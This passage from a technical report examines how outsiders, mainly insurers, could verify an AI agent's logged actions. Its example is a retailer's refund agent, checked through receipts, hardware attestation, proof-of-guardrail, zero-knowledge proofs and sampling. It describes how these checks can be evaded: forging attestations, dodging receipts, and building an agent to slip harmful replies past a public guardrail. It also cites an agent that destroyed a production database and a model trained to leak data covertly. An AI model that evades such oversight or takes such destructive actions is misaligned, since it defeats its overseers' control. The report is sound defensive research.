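A dishonest operator may find it easier to avoid a receipt than to forge one. If an agent calls no participating service, the log is empty, and the owner can't tell whether the agent was idle or acted some other way. For order lookups, address changes and refunds in store credit, the retailer is the receiving service, so its receipt would not be independent evidence.

Figuera tentatively proposes that chosen services issue receipts at regular intervals, whether or not the agent calls them, so that a gap would suggest interference. But the operator could block that traffic too, and regular receipts from the payment company wouldn't reveal a refund in store credit.

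Receipts can also disappear after a service issues them. x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts* describes an optional extension in which the server returns the receipt to the paying software, whose operator can delete any receipt it dislikes. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Google standard for purchases by AI agents, requires the payment processor to send a signed receipt to both the shopping agent and the company that supplied the payment credentials, so deleting one copy leaves another. If the payment company also numbered each customer's receipts consecutively and confirmed the final number to the auditor, any missing receipt would leave a gap in the numbering.

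When a service issues no receipts, an outside notary may be able to supply evidence instead. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes a method in which the notary and the agent's software jointly run the encrypted connection to the service. The notary can't read the messages but signs a commitment to them, a short value that fixes their content. The operator can later reveal selected parts of the messages. *TrustedARI* (2026) notes that such systems work without changes to the service. But the operator chooses which connections to run this way, so the method can prove that a particular refund took place but not that there were no others.

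### Why services have little reason to take part

Figuera acknowledges that no service had adopted Sello by May 2026 and that none had a reason to. A service would have to manage signing keys and would create evidence that customers could use against it, while most of the benefit would go to the agent's owner and its insurer. Figuera thinks this could change if regulators required receipts, if payment systems did not settle transactions without them, or if customers paid more for services that issued them.

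Payments are the most promising area, because both sides already need proof of what happened. AP2 requires merchants and payment processors to return receipts for rejected transactions as well as accepted ones, and treats them as evidence for disputes. It doesn't specify how long anyone must keep them or how an outsider would obtain them, and it allows one company to fill several or all of the protocol's roles. The x402 extension promotes receipts to sellers as proof for "verified purchase" reviews. Its receipts identify the service, the payer, the payment network and the time. The amount appears only in a separate signed offer, and neither the receipt nor the offer describes what the seller delivered. According to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), one directory tracked 1,853 servers that used x402 in mid-May 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many sign receipts.

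An auditor can check refunds without waiting for any of these protocols, because the payment company can, with the retailer's consent, send its own list of refunds straight to the auditor. Signed receipts would be more useful where a service deletes its records quickly or won't answer an auditor's questions, but such a service is also unlikely to issue them voluntarily.

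## What can secure hardware prove about a running agent?

If no outside company will keep a second record of the agent's actions, the retailer could run its harness in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area designed to stop even the machine's owner from tampering with the harness. Intel and AMD sell processors that provide TEEs, and cloud companies rent them out. The hardware can also sign a statement identifying the code it loaded. Producing and checking this statement is called remote attestation.

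### How remote attestation works

Suppose the retailer publishes the code of its harness, including the rule that blocks refunds above $200 without a grant, but keeps its system prompt private. An auditor could then check which harness is running:

1. The retailer loads the harness into the TEE, and the hardware computes a hash of the code, called the measurement.
2. The auditor sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
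3. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurement and the nonce, using a key that the retailer should be unable to read.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates. It also checks the nonce, so the retailer can't reuse an old statement.
5. The auditor builds the published code itself, hashes it and compares the result with the measurement.

If the retailer had changed the limit in the code from $200 to $2,000, the two hashes would differ. But if the harness reads its limit from a settings file after the hardware measures the code, the retailer could change the limit without changing the hash. The limit therefore has to be part of the measured code.

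The IETF's *RFC 9334*, a general architecture for attestation, distinguishes the verifier, which checks the evidence, from the relying party, which acts on the result. An insurer could therefore pay a specialist firm to check the evidence. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes attestation for a public agency that scores grant applications with AI. The attestation would show applicants that their unaltered application was scored with the approved model and rubric, but not that the score was fair.

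### Three different claims

The steps above support only the claim that the TEE loaded particular code. They don't show that this code handled a particular refund in July.

To prove that an output came from the code, the harness has to hash the output and have the hardware include that hash in the signed statement. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested this with a synthetic record of an agent's action and an emulated security chip. The check passed when the evidence was valid, reported a mismatch when Sokolov changed the value standing in for the model's hash, and rejected both an old statement and a forged outcome. Because neither the chip nor the record was real, the experiment shows that the method can work, but not that real hardware would withstand an attack.

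A third claim, that all of the agent's traffic went through the measured code, needs evidence from outside the TEE. The retailer could run a second copy of the agent on an ordinary server, or throw away the signed statements for 300 awkward refunds. As a remedy, the TEE could create a signing key that never leaves it, and the payment company could reject any refund without that key's signature. Like receipts, this would need the payment company's cooperation and wouldn't cover refunds in store credit.

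*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a system that attests whether the actions of an agent on a shared computing cluster fit the job it was authorized to do. This attestation is closer to what an auditor wants to know, but covers only the actions the system observes.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's messages or tool calls and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets users verify that a named guardrail ran before they received a reply.

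The TEE first loads and measures an open-source wrapper program that contains the guardrail. The developer then loads the private agent, and the wrapper handles all the agent's inputs and outputs. For each reply, the hardware signs the wrapper's measurement together with a hash of the user's message and the reply. A user can check this signed record offline without seeing the agent's prompts.

The researchers tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a rented Amazon Web Services machine. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed statement in 100, and the agent's reply in another 100. Verification caught all 210 changes. Any sound use of hashes and signatures should catch changes like these, so the result mainly shows that the software works as designed.

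Running inside the TEE made the guardrails and the agent's replies 25% to 38% slower. In one test the average reply took 2.83 seconds instead of 2.05. Producing each attestation added about 100 milliseconds, and verifying it took about 5. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small ordinary machine used for comparison, mainly because the TEE has to hold all of its software in memory. Over a 92-day quarter this comes to about $424 instead of $23, so the retailer could easily afford it if one machine were enough.

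The guardrail's accuracy is a more serious problem. Llama Guard 3, one of the two guardrails tested, caught 54% of the unsafe examples. If the retailer's agent handled 1,000 similar unsafe examples, about 460 would get through, each with valid proof that the guardrail had checked it. Safe examples made up 41% of those the guardrail flagged.

Besides relying on these errors, a dishonest developer could deliberately get around the guardrail. Its code has to be public for the proof to work, so the developer can study it and design an agent that gets harmful replies past it. If the agent can run commands inside the TEE, it may be able to avoid the guardrail altogether. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting what the developer loads to prompts and other text that can't run as code, and they warn against advertising the proof as proof of safety.

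Attestation would be more useful for the retailer's refund rule than for a classifier, because a reviewer can tell whether a rule that compares an amount with $200 is correct by reading it, while a classifier's mistakes only become apparent through testing. But the attestation would still be valid if the retailer's authorization server had issued a grant that no employee approved.

### Linking a test result to the model in use

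Customers may also want to know that the model answering them is the one that passed a safety test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prove this without revealing the model to the auditor or the test questions to the model's provider. Both parties send encrypted files to a TEE, which runs the test and signs a statement linking the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.

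When the provider later offers the model to users, another TEE loads it only if its hash matches the one in that statement. Each reply comes with a new statement linking the model, prompt, reply and score. The hash check would also catch honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version. But none of this makes the test itself more informative, and an insurer can learn very little about mistaken refunds from a good score for avoiding toxic language.

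The prototype was slow and expensive because it ran the model on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 100-token reply would take about 54 seconds. Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without a TEE and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models.

Memory limits also forced the researchers to use a compressed version of Llama 3.1, which scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test. The uncompressed version scored 58.9%, though some other settings differed too. The design lets a provider prove that one model is a compressed copy of another, but a safety score for the copy may not apply to the original.

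Newer GPUs avoid much of the slowdown that protection causes. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same server with and without protection. Well-configured systems lost about 1–3% of their speed when answering users, and training a model was 10–13% slower. Standard software lost 30–40%, largely because protection delays every instruction that the main processor sends to the GPU. In a synthetic test with 181 instructions per step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long when the processor sent the instructions one at a time, but only 1.04 times as long when it sent them as a single group.

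The authors work for Confidential.ai, a vendor that benefits from low figures. They tested one physical server and didn't measure how long attestation or start-up takes. Even so, the results suggest that speed is no longer a good reason for a model provider to refuse.

### Checking the model from its answers

Without the provider's cooperation, an auditor has to infer the model's identity from its output. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes identifying the model from verifying the running code with a TEE, since knowing which code is running doesn't establish which model produced a reply. The guardrail experiment has this gap because both the agent's model and Llama Guard ran on outside services. The TEE could prove that the wrapper had requested a verdict from Llama Guard, but not that the verdict it received came from Llama Guard.

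Model substitution is a realistic concern. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites research in which 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models produced outputs that didn't statistically match those of the official model. Some of these services may have been honest but used unusual settings.

*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to separate the two explanations. The auditor sends 200 prompts, then uses its own copy of the model the provider claims to run to calculate how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it. A provider's settings tend to make all the replies more surprising or all of them less surprising, so the method first corrects for that shift. It then flags the service if too many replies still look out of place.

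The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% across 26 services that appeared to be honest. In simulations of providers that answered 10% of requests with a different model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the claimed model, and in one of those the test never detected it. An insurer might care about this kind of change if the older release makes more mistakes.

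An audit cost less than $0.16 in service fees. The method requires the claimed model's weights, the numbers that define it, so it works for openly published models such as Qwen and Gemma but not for agents whose model weights are secret.

Other methods need less access. *One Token Is Enough* builds a fingerprint from a model's one-token answers to trivial questions. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) has a trusted auditor use secret test material and examine the reasoning summaries shown to users. But testing a service in December can't establish which model handled a refund in July.

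### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation depends on the signing key staying secret and the hardware measuring the code correctly. In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat these protections. KU Leuven reported that its Battering RAM attack worked against Intel and AMD servers with equipment costing less than 50 euros. The attack leaves no trace, and the researchers say the weakness can't easily be fixed because it lies in the hardware's design.

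TEE.fail, disclosed the same year, affected newer systems. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, researchers used it to extract attestation keys, which let them run AI work unprotected on Nvidia GPUs and still pass attestation. Intel and AMD responded that their products aren't meant to withstand physical attacks. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that brief access to a server was enough to forge attestations on Intel's current technology.

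These attacks matter most when the operator has physical access to the machine. If the retailer runs its agent on a server in its own office, it could run a harness with no refund limit and give the insurer checking its claim a valid signature for the published harness. On a rented machine in a large data center, the retailer would need help from someone inside.

### Proof of location

An ordinary attestation doesn't reveal where the machine is, so the insurer can't tell these two cases apart. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence from a second security chip that the cloud company has certified, and links it to the TEE's attestation so that both must come from the same machine. This approach assumes that a cloud company would lose more from a damaged reputation than it could gain by tampering with its own servers. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model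 and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler approach, in which cloud companies publish lists of their processors' unique identifiers.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a scheme in which the organization guarding a machine signs a certificate for the processor's identifier. The auditor compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. An attacker can't pass this check with a key stolen from a processor elsewhere, because the chip maker's certificate ties each key to its own processor. The check added about 5 milliseconds on Intel hardware. The organization can withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chip maker. AMD and Intel have comparable schemes, but each covers only its maker's chips, and AMD's is mainly for cloud companies.

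Any organization can issue these certificates, including the retailer. An insurer could not rely on a certificate that the retailer issued for a server in its own office, so the issuer has to be a company that the insurer trusts to keep the retailer away from the hardware.

XCA's *Mior* (2026) is a software-only attack that lets a malicious host forge attestations on AMD systems without physical access. If the retailer rented a whole physical server and controlled its host software, proof that the server was in a reputable data center wouldn't rule out such an attack.

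The connection between client and server can also be a weak point. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarizes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a client could verify a genuine server but unknowingly send its data to a compromised one. None of the seven methods tested for tying an attestation to a connection prevented this. Sakurai argues that certificates for individual machines could help here too.

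### Whom the outside party still has to trust

Sokolov acknowledges that attestation shifts the need for trust rather than removing it. The insurer has to trust the chip maker to certify only genuine hardware and to respond when researchers find a flaw. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which result to believe. But a failure in any one of those systems would then expose the model and test questions.

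The cloud host has to keep the retailer and its own staff from tampering with the machine. In both AWS prototypes, AWS also provided the attestation, so the host and the hardware vendor weren't independent. That attestation would do little to reassure an insurer worried about collusion.

Somebody also has to review the measured code, because a matching hash shows only that the TEE loaded the published version, including any mistakes. If the retailer released a new version of its harness every week, reviewers would have about 13 to approve each quarter. Jin and colleagues expect that few users will assess guardrail code themselves and that most will rely on the judgment of a wider community of researchers and testers.

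If the agent uses an external model service, the insurer has to trust the service's operator to run the model it names. The harness can check that it has connected to the genuine service, but it can't check what the service runs. This matters a great deal if the insurer prices a policy around a particular model. It matters less for the retailer's claim about refunds, because a correctly written $200 rule blocks an unapproved refund whichever model requests it.

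## Can outsiders check a log without seeing prompts or customer data?

An insurer wants to check that the retailer paid no refund above $200 without a grant. It needs each refund's amount and the grant that covers it, but those records also contain customer data that the retailer can't hand over. One option is to run the audit inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), where the insurer can't read the data. Other methods work on ordinary machines, and they differ in what they reveal, what they prove and how much computation they need.

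### Redaction and hashing

The simplest method is to black out the customer data and send the rest. But a redacted entry no longer matches the checkpoint that the insurer holds, because the checkpoint covers the full entry. The insurer can't tell whether the retailer removed only a name or also changed $340 to $190. Redacting before the harness writes the entry doesn't help either. Oswal (2026) points out in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* that the log then commits to something other than what happened, and an auditor can't tell what is missing.

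Oswal's own system, which runs in a few private pilots, hashes all of an action's details before reducing them. Fields that a rule needs and that identify nobody, such as the number of attachments, leave the agent's machine unchanged. The system replaces identifying fields with less revealing values, so it sends only the domain of an email address and, for a payee, only whether the payee is on the company's approved list. All other details stay on the machine. An auditor who later obtains the full details can hash them and compare the result with the log.

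Outsiders still have to trust the agent's software to compute the hash correctly, because nobody else sees the data. The substitutes can also fail, as when one early version kept the identifier that Oswal had written it to remove.

Hashing alone may not hide the data either. Suppose the retailer replaces each amount in its log with its hash. There are only 20,000 possible amounts from $0.01 to $200.00, so anyone with the log can hash them all in a fraction of a second and match the results against the log to reveal every refund in that range. Finding a $340 refund would take 34,000 attempts.

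As with deleted entries, the remedy is to join a random number, called a salt, to the amount before hashing:

commitment = H(salt ‖ amount)

A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Trying them all for a single amount would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion attempts a second. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *selective disclosure mechanics*, a guide for software developers, says each hidden item needs its own salt. If the retailer used the same salt for every refund, revealing that salt for one refund would expose them all.

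The result is a commitment. It hides the amount until the retailer reveals the amount and the salt, and the retailer can't substitute a different amount later. *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing limits on agents, logs the sensitive arguments of tool calls as hash commitments for this reason. Oswal's published formula has no salt, which hardly matters for an email with a long body but would make a short refund request easier to guess.

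### Opening a random sample

Commitments let an auditor test a log while seeing only a small part of it:

1. The retailer sends the auditor a checkpoint that covers commitments to all 4,000 refunds above $200.
2. The auditor picks some of the refunds at random.
3. The retailer opens those refunds by revealing their contents and salts.
4. The auditor hashes the contents, confirms that the checkpoint covers them, and looks for each grant in the authorization server's records.

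The order matters because a retailer that knew in advance which entries would be selected could repair only those. If the retailer worries that the auditor will look up particular shoppers, they can use a public random number drawn after step 1 to select the entries.

How many refunds should the auditor open? If 1% of them break the rule, each random pick has a 99% chance of missing the problem. For a 95% chance of catching at least one violation, the chance that all *n* picks miss must be no more than 5%:

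0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The auditor therefore needs to open 299 refunds. This number barely depends on the log's size, so it would also be enough for a log of a million entries. For 4,000 refunds, slightly fewer are enough, because the auditor never picks the same one twice. The proofs that the checkpoint covers the opened refunds would take up about 115 KB.

*Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) describes a related use of random sampling. A customer can check that a storage company still has a large file by testing random blocks, without downloading the whole file.

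Sampling is poor at finding rare problems. To have a 95% chance of catching a problem that affects one entry in 1,000, the auditor would need to open 2,995 entries. For one in 10,000, the auditor would need to open 29,956. If only one of the 4,000 refunds lacked a grant, a sample of 299 would include it 7.5% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it would require opening 3,800. An insurer can rely on a sample to detect frequent small errors, but not to detect a single $400,000 mistake.

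The retailer must also be able and willing to open what the auditor picks. *aiAuthZ*, for example, erases the content of old entries, so nobody can open them later. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves the parties to agree on who stores the evidence and when the operator must disclose it. As in ordinary audit sampling, the auditor should count a refund that the retailer can't or won't open as a failure.

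### Showing only some fields

*Agent Flight Recorder* gives each event its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. But each key unlocks everything in its event, which may be more than the auditor needs, and a court order for a batch's key would expose the whole batch.

*Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) is an internet standard for revealing individual fields of a signed record while hiding others. The issuer salts and hashes each field separately, then signs the result. The holder can then reveal, for example, an amount and its salt without revealing a name.

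To satisfy the insurer, the retailer may only need to open the amount of every refund in the log, and the time and grant number of every refund above $200. A program could then check every refund against the rule at almost no cost, and would find any violation in the log. The retailer has to open the smaller amounts too, because otherwise it could label a $340 refund as a small one.

The insurer would learn no names, but it would see the full pattern of refunds, which might be useful to a competitor. Someone with access to a shopper's bank statement could also match the amount and date to a particular refund. The insurer should choose the fields before the retailer opens any, since a retailer that makes the choice can hide embarrassing ones.

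### Zero-knowledge proofs

If even the amounts are too sensitive to share, the retailer can use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, Gopalakrishna (2026) built and measured a gateway that checks such proofs before an agent may act. In the main example, a trading agent proves that a client's order is within a $10 million limit without revealing that it is for $7.35 million.

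The proof starts from a type of commitment that allows arithmetic on hidden numbers. For a refund of *v* cents, the retailer picks a random number *r* and computes

C = *v*G + *r*H

where G and H are fixed public values. The random number does the same job as a salt. To test *v* against a limit of 20,000 cents, the verifier computes 20,000G − C, which is a commitment to 20,000 − *v*. The retailer then proves that both hidden numbers lie between 0 and 2³² − 1.

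For a $150 refund the two numbers are 15,000 and 5,000, so the proof succeeds. For a $340 refund the second number is −14,000. In this kind of arithmetic a negative number wraps around to a huge positive one outside the permitted range, so the retailer can't produce a valid proof. Gopalakrishna's simpler version proves the range by splitting each number into binary digits and showing that every digit is 0 or 1, without revealing which. The proof takes 28.3 KB for each 32-bit number, compared with 608 bytes for another method called Bulletproofs.

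With Bulletproofs, a proof took 6.2 milliseconds to create and 1.0 to verify on one ordinary processor core. If each of the retailer's half a million quarterly tool calls needed a proof, the proofs would take about 52 minutes to create and would occupy about 304 MB. The gateway rejected altered proofs and proofs reused for another order. It also rejected 2,000 random forgeries, though security depends on the mathematics rather than that test.

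These figures cover only the $200 limit. The retailer's full rule allows any refund up to that limit, and a larger one only if it has a grant that matches its order and amount. Gopalakrishna's design allows such combined rules, but Gopalakrishna leaves measuring them for later. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) is closer to the grant condition. It defines evidence that one specific request satisfied a policy, without revealing the private details of the authorization, and uses an existing prototype to argue that this is feasible.

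Gopalakrishna designed the gateway mainly for agents within one company, whose governance team signs each rule so that a compromised agent can't substitute a looser one. An insurer would need its own checks, because the retailer would control that team. It should confirm that the signed limit is $200, verify the proofs on its own machine, and check that every refund in the log has a valid proof.

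### A valid proof about a false number

A larger problem is that the proof covers the number in the commitment, which may differ from the number the payment company received. If the retailer pays $340 but commits to $190, it can produce a valid proof that the refund was below $200. Gopalakrishna calls this problem source integrity and considers it a more serious limit on such systems than the computation the proofs require.

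One remedy is for the system that holds the original figure to sign the commitment. The signer must be independent of the retailer, so here it should be the payment company.

Gopalakrishna also describes a way to tie the proof to a TEE's attestation, which lets a verifier learn which program read the number. The proof and the attestation each contain a hash that depends on the other, so the retailer can't pair a genuine attestation with a different proof. The tests used a mock attestation service whose secret anyone could work out, so they show that the steps work together but don't measure security on real hardware. Even with real hardware, the retailer could feed false data to the right program unless that program had its own encrypted connection to the payment company.

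Proofs about a whole log have the same weakness. *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (Jing and Qi, 2025) describes an audit for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. After a session, the agent publishes a hash of each message, a count of each message type, and a proof that the counts match the hidden messages. The retailer could use a similar method to report how many refund requests its agent made without showing any of them.

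The prototype handled eight message types and messages of at most 64 bytes, much shorter than the refund entry at the start of this report. With eight messages per session, the audit added less than 4.14% communication overhead. The agent supplies its own messages, so it can omit one before the count begins. The published formula adds no salt to the hashes, so an outsider could guess a short message and check the guess against its hash.

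### Claims that depend on meaning

A proof suits a claim like "the amount is below the limit", which compares two numbers in known fields, but not "the agent disclosed nothing confidential", because someone has to interpret the conversation to check it. For example, giving an order number to the shopper who placed the order is harmless, but giving it to her former husband may be a breach. Gopalakrishna gives the similar example of whether a message is appropriate for a client, and concludes that such judgements don't reduce cleanly to arithmetic.

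The retailer could have an AI model classify each conversation and prove that the model ran correctly. According to research that Gopalakrishna cites, one proof for a model with 13 billion parameters takes about 15 minutes. At that rate, one proof for each of the retailer's 100,000 cases would take nearly three years of computing. Even with a valid proof, the model could still have misclassified the conversation.

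*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies checks that depend on an outside source, such as a physician's judgement or a laboratory test. It proves that no general method can make all such checks zero-knowledge, even if the verifier has plenty of time.

The idea behind the proof also applies to the retailer. Suppose a privacy expert must judge whether a conversation disclosed anything confidential. A dishonest retailer could invent the expert's opinion and otherwise follow the honest procedure, and its messages to the insurer would look the same as an honest retailer's. The insurer could detect the lie only by asking the expert about that conversation, which would require knowing what the conversation contained. The theorem uses a source that gives random answers, so it rules out a method that works for every claim, but private checks of particular claims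 may still be possible.

Chiesa and colleagues also showed that the problem can be avoided if the expert signs each opinion together with the conversation it concerns. The retailer can then prove in zero knowledge that it holds a conversation and a favourable opinion of it with a valid signature. They proved that this works for every check of this kind, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The expert still sees the conversation, and the insurer has to trust the expert to sign only genuine opinions. A payment company would do the same for the retailer's other claim by signing refund amounts.

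An AI model inside a TEE could replace the expert. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), such a model inspects private files, answers an outsider's questions about them and signs the results. In *πCreds* (2026), Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues built a system that fetches private records directly from sources such as banks and email accounts, has a model answer a fixed question about them, and issues a signed certificate with the answer.

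Their work also shows how each side could abuse such a system. The party being examined can't edit its bank's records, but it can make real purchases to influence the model's answer. The party that trains the model could make it leak private facts through answers that look normal, for example by giving men even-numbered scores and women odd-numbered ones. A yes-or-no answer leaves less room for such leaks than a written report.

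### Auditing encrypted data

An outside security firm may know more than the retailer about attacks on agents, but it would normally have to see a tool call to judge it. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes SealCall, a system that avoids this by using homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

Before the agent acts, software the retailer controls turns the task, the proposed call and the relevant history into a list of numbers and encrypts it. The firm measures how similar the encrypted list is to encrypted examples of unsafe calls and returns encrypted scores. The retailer's software decrypts the scores and blocks the call if the highest is over a threshold.

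The test set contained 1,252 calls from public benchmarks, 535 of them unsafe. SealCall's average F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe calls caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.840 out of 1. SealCall also flagged 11.2% of the safe calls. At that rate, the retailer would get about 56,000 false alarms a quarter from half a million safe calls.

The encrypted and unencrypted decisions agreed in all 760 comparisons, so encryption didn't cause these errors. A simpler scoring method that could use the same kind of encryption did better, with an F1 of 0.913. In one typical setup, SealCall's encrypted scoring took 0.176 seconds per call, and preparing the data brought the total to about 0.66 seconds, not counting network delays.

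SealCall did badly when only the user's authorization changed. In 80 scenarios, the researchers kept the proposed call and its history the same but changed details such as the permitted recipient or purpose. Each scenario had a safe and an unsafe version, each worded two ways, and SealCall didn't get all four right in any scenario. A $340 refund with a grant might differ from one without only in its authorization, so the retailer would do better with an ordinary rule.

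The system also gives an insurer no evidence as it stands. Only the retailer can decrypt the scores, so the security firm never learns whether a call was safe or whether the retailer blocked it. Luo and colleagues assume that the firm computes the scores honestly, since a dishonest firm could return a false score without being caught.

### Totals with added noise

Insurers often need only totals, such as how many refunds lacked a grant, but exact totals can still reveal something about one person. If the count rises from 12 to 13 on a day when only one shopper received a refund, anyone who knows she was the only one learns that her refund lacked a grant. Surapani and colleagues suggest differential privacy as one way to balance the completeness of a log against the privacy of the people in it.

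Differential privacy adds random noise to a total before publication. A setting called ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can affect the result, so no published figure may be more than e^ε times as likely with that person's data as without it. If each shopper can add at most one to the count, the retailer can meet this limit by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero.

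With ε = 0.5 the noise scale is 2, and the published count is within six of the true one 95% of the time. If 300 refunds lacked a grant, the insurer would usually see a figure between 294 and 306, which is accurate enough to set a premium. But if the true count is zero or one, the insurer can hardly tell which. Its best rule is to assume a violation when the published figure is above 0.5, and that rule would be wrong 39% of the time for either count.

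Raising ε to 5 would cut the error to about 4%. But a published figure could then be up to 148 times as likely with the shopper's data as without it, which is very weak protection. Differential privacy is designed to hide whether any one person is in the data, so it will also hide a single refund that would disprove a claim about every refund.

Noise can also make cheating harder to detect. A dishonest retailer could draw the noise repeatedly and publish the lowest result, or add noise to a false count. An auditor could prevent repeated draws by making the retailer commit to its random numbers first, but checking the count still requires one of the other methods. Frequent reports weaken the privacy protection because readers can average out the noise.

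### What metadata reveals

Even when an entry's content is hidden, outsiders can see that the entry exists. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves the tool's name and the time unencrypted. A competitor could see from those fields alone that refunds tripled in the week after the retailer launched a new coffee machine, and guess that the machine was faulty. The names of the services an agent contacts may also reveal a new supplier or a planned sale.

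Zero-knowledge proofs also leak information about an agent's activity. Gopalakrishna notes that observers can still see which rule an agent invoked, how often and when, so a burst of checks on order limits reveals trading activity. In SealCall, the security firm sees the timing of every request.

The retailer could send its proofs in daily batches and add dummy entries so that every batch is the same size. Gopalakrishna mentions batching and padding as remedies but didn't test them. But batching gives the retailer more time to alter entries before anyone else holds a checkpoint, and dummy entries hide the number of refunds, which the insurer needs to calculate a rate.

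### A confidential human auditor

The traditional alternative is to let one person see everything and report only a conclusion. The retailer hires an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, the auditor reads the records on the retailer's premises, and the insurer receives a signed opinion. Chiesa and colleagues give a similar example, in which a physician tells an employer that a worker is fit to work at heights without sharing the medical records.

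A human auditor can judge meaning and may notice problems that nobody thought to write a rule about. If the auditor needed five minutes per conversation, reviewing 299 conversations would take about 25 hours and cost about $5,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. A zero-knowledge proof costs almost nothing to run, but specialists have to write and review its software, and may have to do so again when the policy changes, so a human auditor is probably cheaper for one audit a year.

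Proofs are more useful than auditors for frequent or instant checks. A payment company could verify a proof in a millisecond and reject any refund without one, which no auditor could do for every refund. Proofs also avoid giving another person access to customer data, for which the retailer may need a legal basis.

The auditor has to be trustworthy as well as discreet, even though the retailer usually pays the fee. Commitments help here too. If the insurer holds a checkpoint before the auditor arrives, the auditor can confirm that the retailer is showing the records it committed to, without the insurer seeing them.

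### Which method suits which claim

| Claim | Suitable method | What the outsider sees | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| This $340 refund had a grant | Open that entry's amount and grant | Those fields | That the entry is true |
| Fewer than 1% of large refunds lacked a grant | Open 299 random entries | Those entries, or chosen fields from them | That there are no rare violations or missing entries |
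| Every refund above $200 had a grant | Open the amount of every refund and the grant of every large one | Amounts, times and grant numbers | That the log is complete and true |
| The same claim, with the amounts hidden | A zero-knowledge proof for every refund, with amounts signed by the payment company | The number and timing of the proofs | That no refund bypassed the payment company |
| About 300 refunds lacked a grant | A total with differential privacy | One approximate number | Whether the retailer counted correctly |
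| The agent disclosed nothing confidential | A confidential auditor, or an AI model in a TEE | A signed opinion | That the opinion is right, and holds for conversations outside the sample |
| An outside firm screens tool calls without reading them | Encrypted scoring | Encrypted data and the timing of requests | That the retailer acted on the scores |

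## Can insurers predict and price losses from agent logs?

Even if an insurer could verify every refund in the retailer's log, it would still have to estimate what the agent will cost in claims next year. The insurer also has other uses for the log, and each requires different evidence.

Before selling a policy, the insurer decides whether to accept the retailer and what to charge. It needs claims from many similar businesses to do this, because one retailer's log can't show which patterns tend to come before a loss.

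During the policy, the insurer wants to know whether the risk has changed, for instance because the retailer raised the refund limit from $200 to $5,000. Regular reports on settings and model versions would be enough for this. Preventing a loss requires something much faster than a weekly summary. Xu and colleagues cite a report that an AI agent destroyed a production database at the software company PocketOS in nine seconds.

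After a loss, the insurer needs a complete and trustworthy record of one incident, not a prediction. A log that is useless for setting a premium may therefore still be very good for settling a claim.

### Pricing without a claims history

Trout and colleagues propose a formula for the premium:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of a typical incident, probability is the chance of an incident per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. The next three terms adjust for the agent's safeguards, the industry, and the chance that many clients suffer losses at once.

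Suppose the retailer's agent handles 400,000 cases a year and makes one mistaken refund per 1,000 cases, at an average cost of $50. The expected loss is $20,000 a year. If the insurer multiplies this by 0.9 for good safeguards, 1.0 for retail and 1.3 for accumulation, and wants a margin of 10% of the premium, the premium is $26,000. If the log missed half of the mistakes and the insurer relied on it, the premium would be $13,000, which is less than the $20,000 expected loss.

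In this scheme, logs mainly measure exposure. Trout and colleagues would estimate probability by running the agent on realistic tasks and counting its failures. They would estimate severity from past incidents and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to see how much damage they can cause. Both methods assess the current agent, whereas claims data describe older versions.

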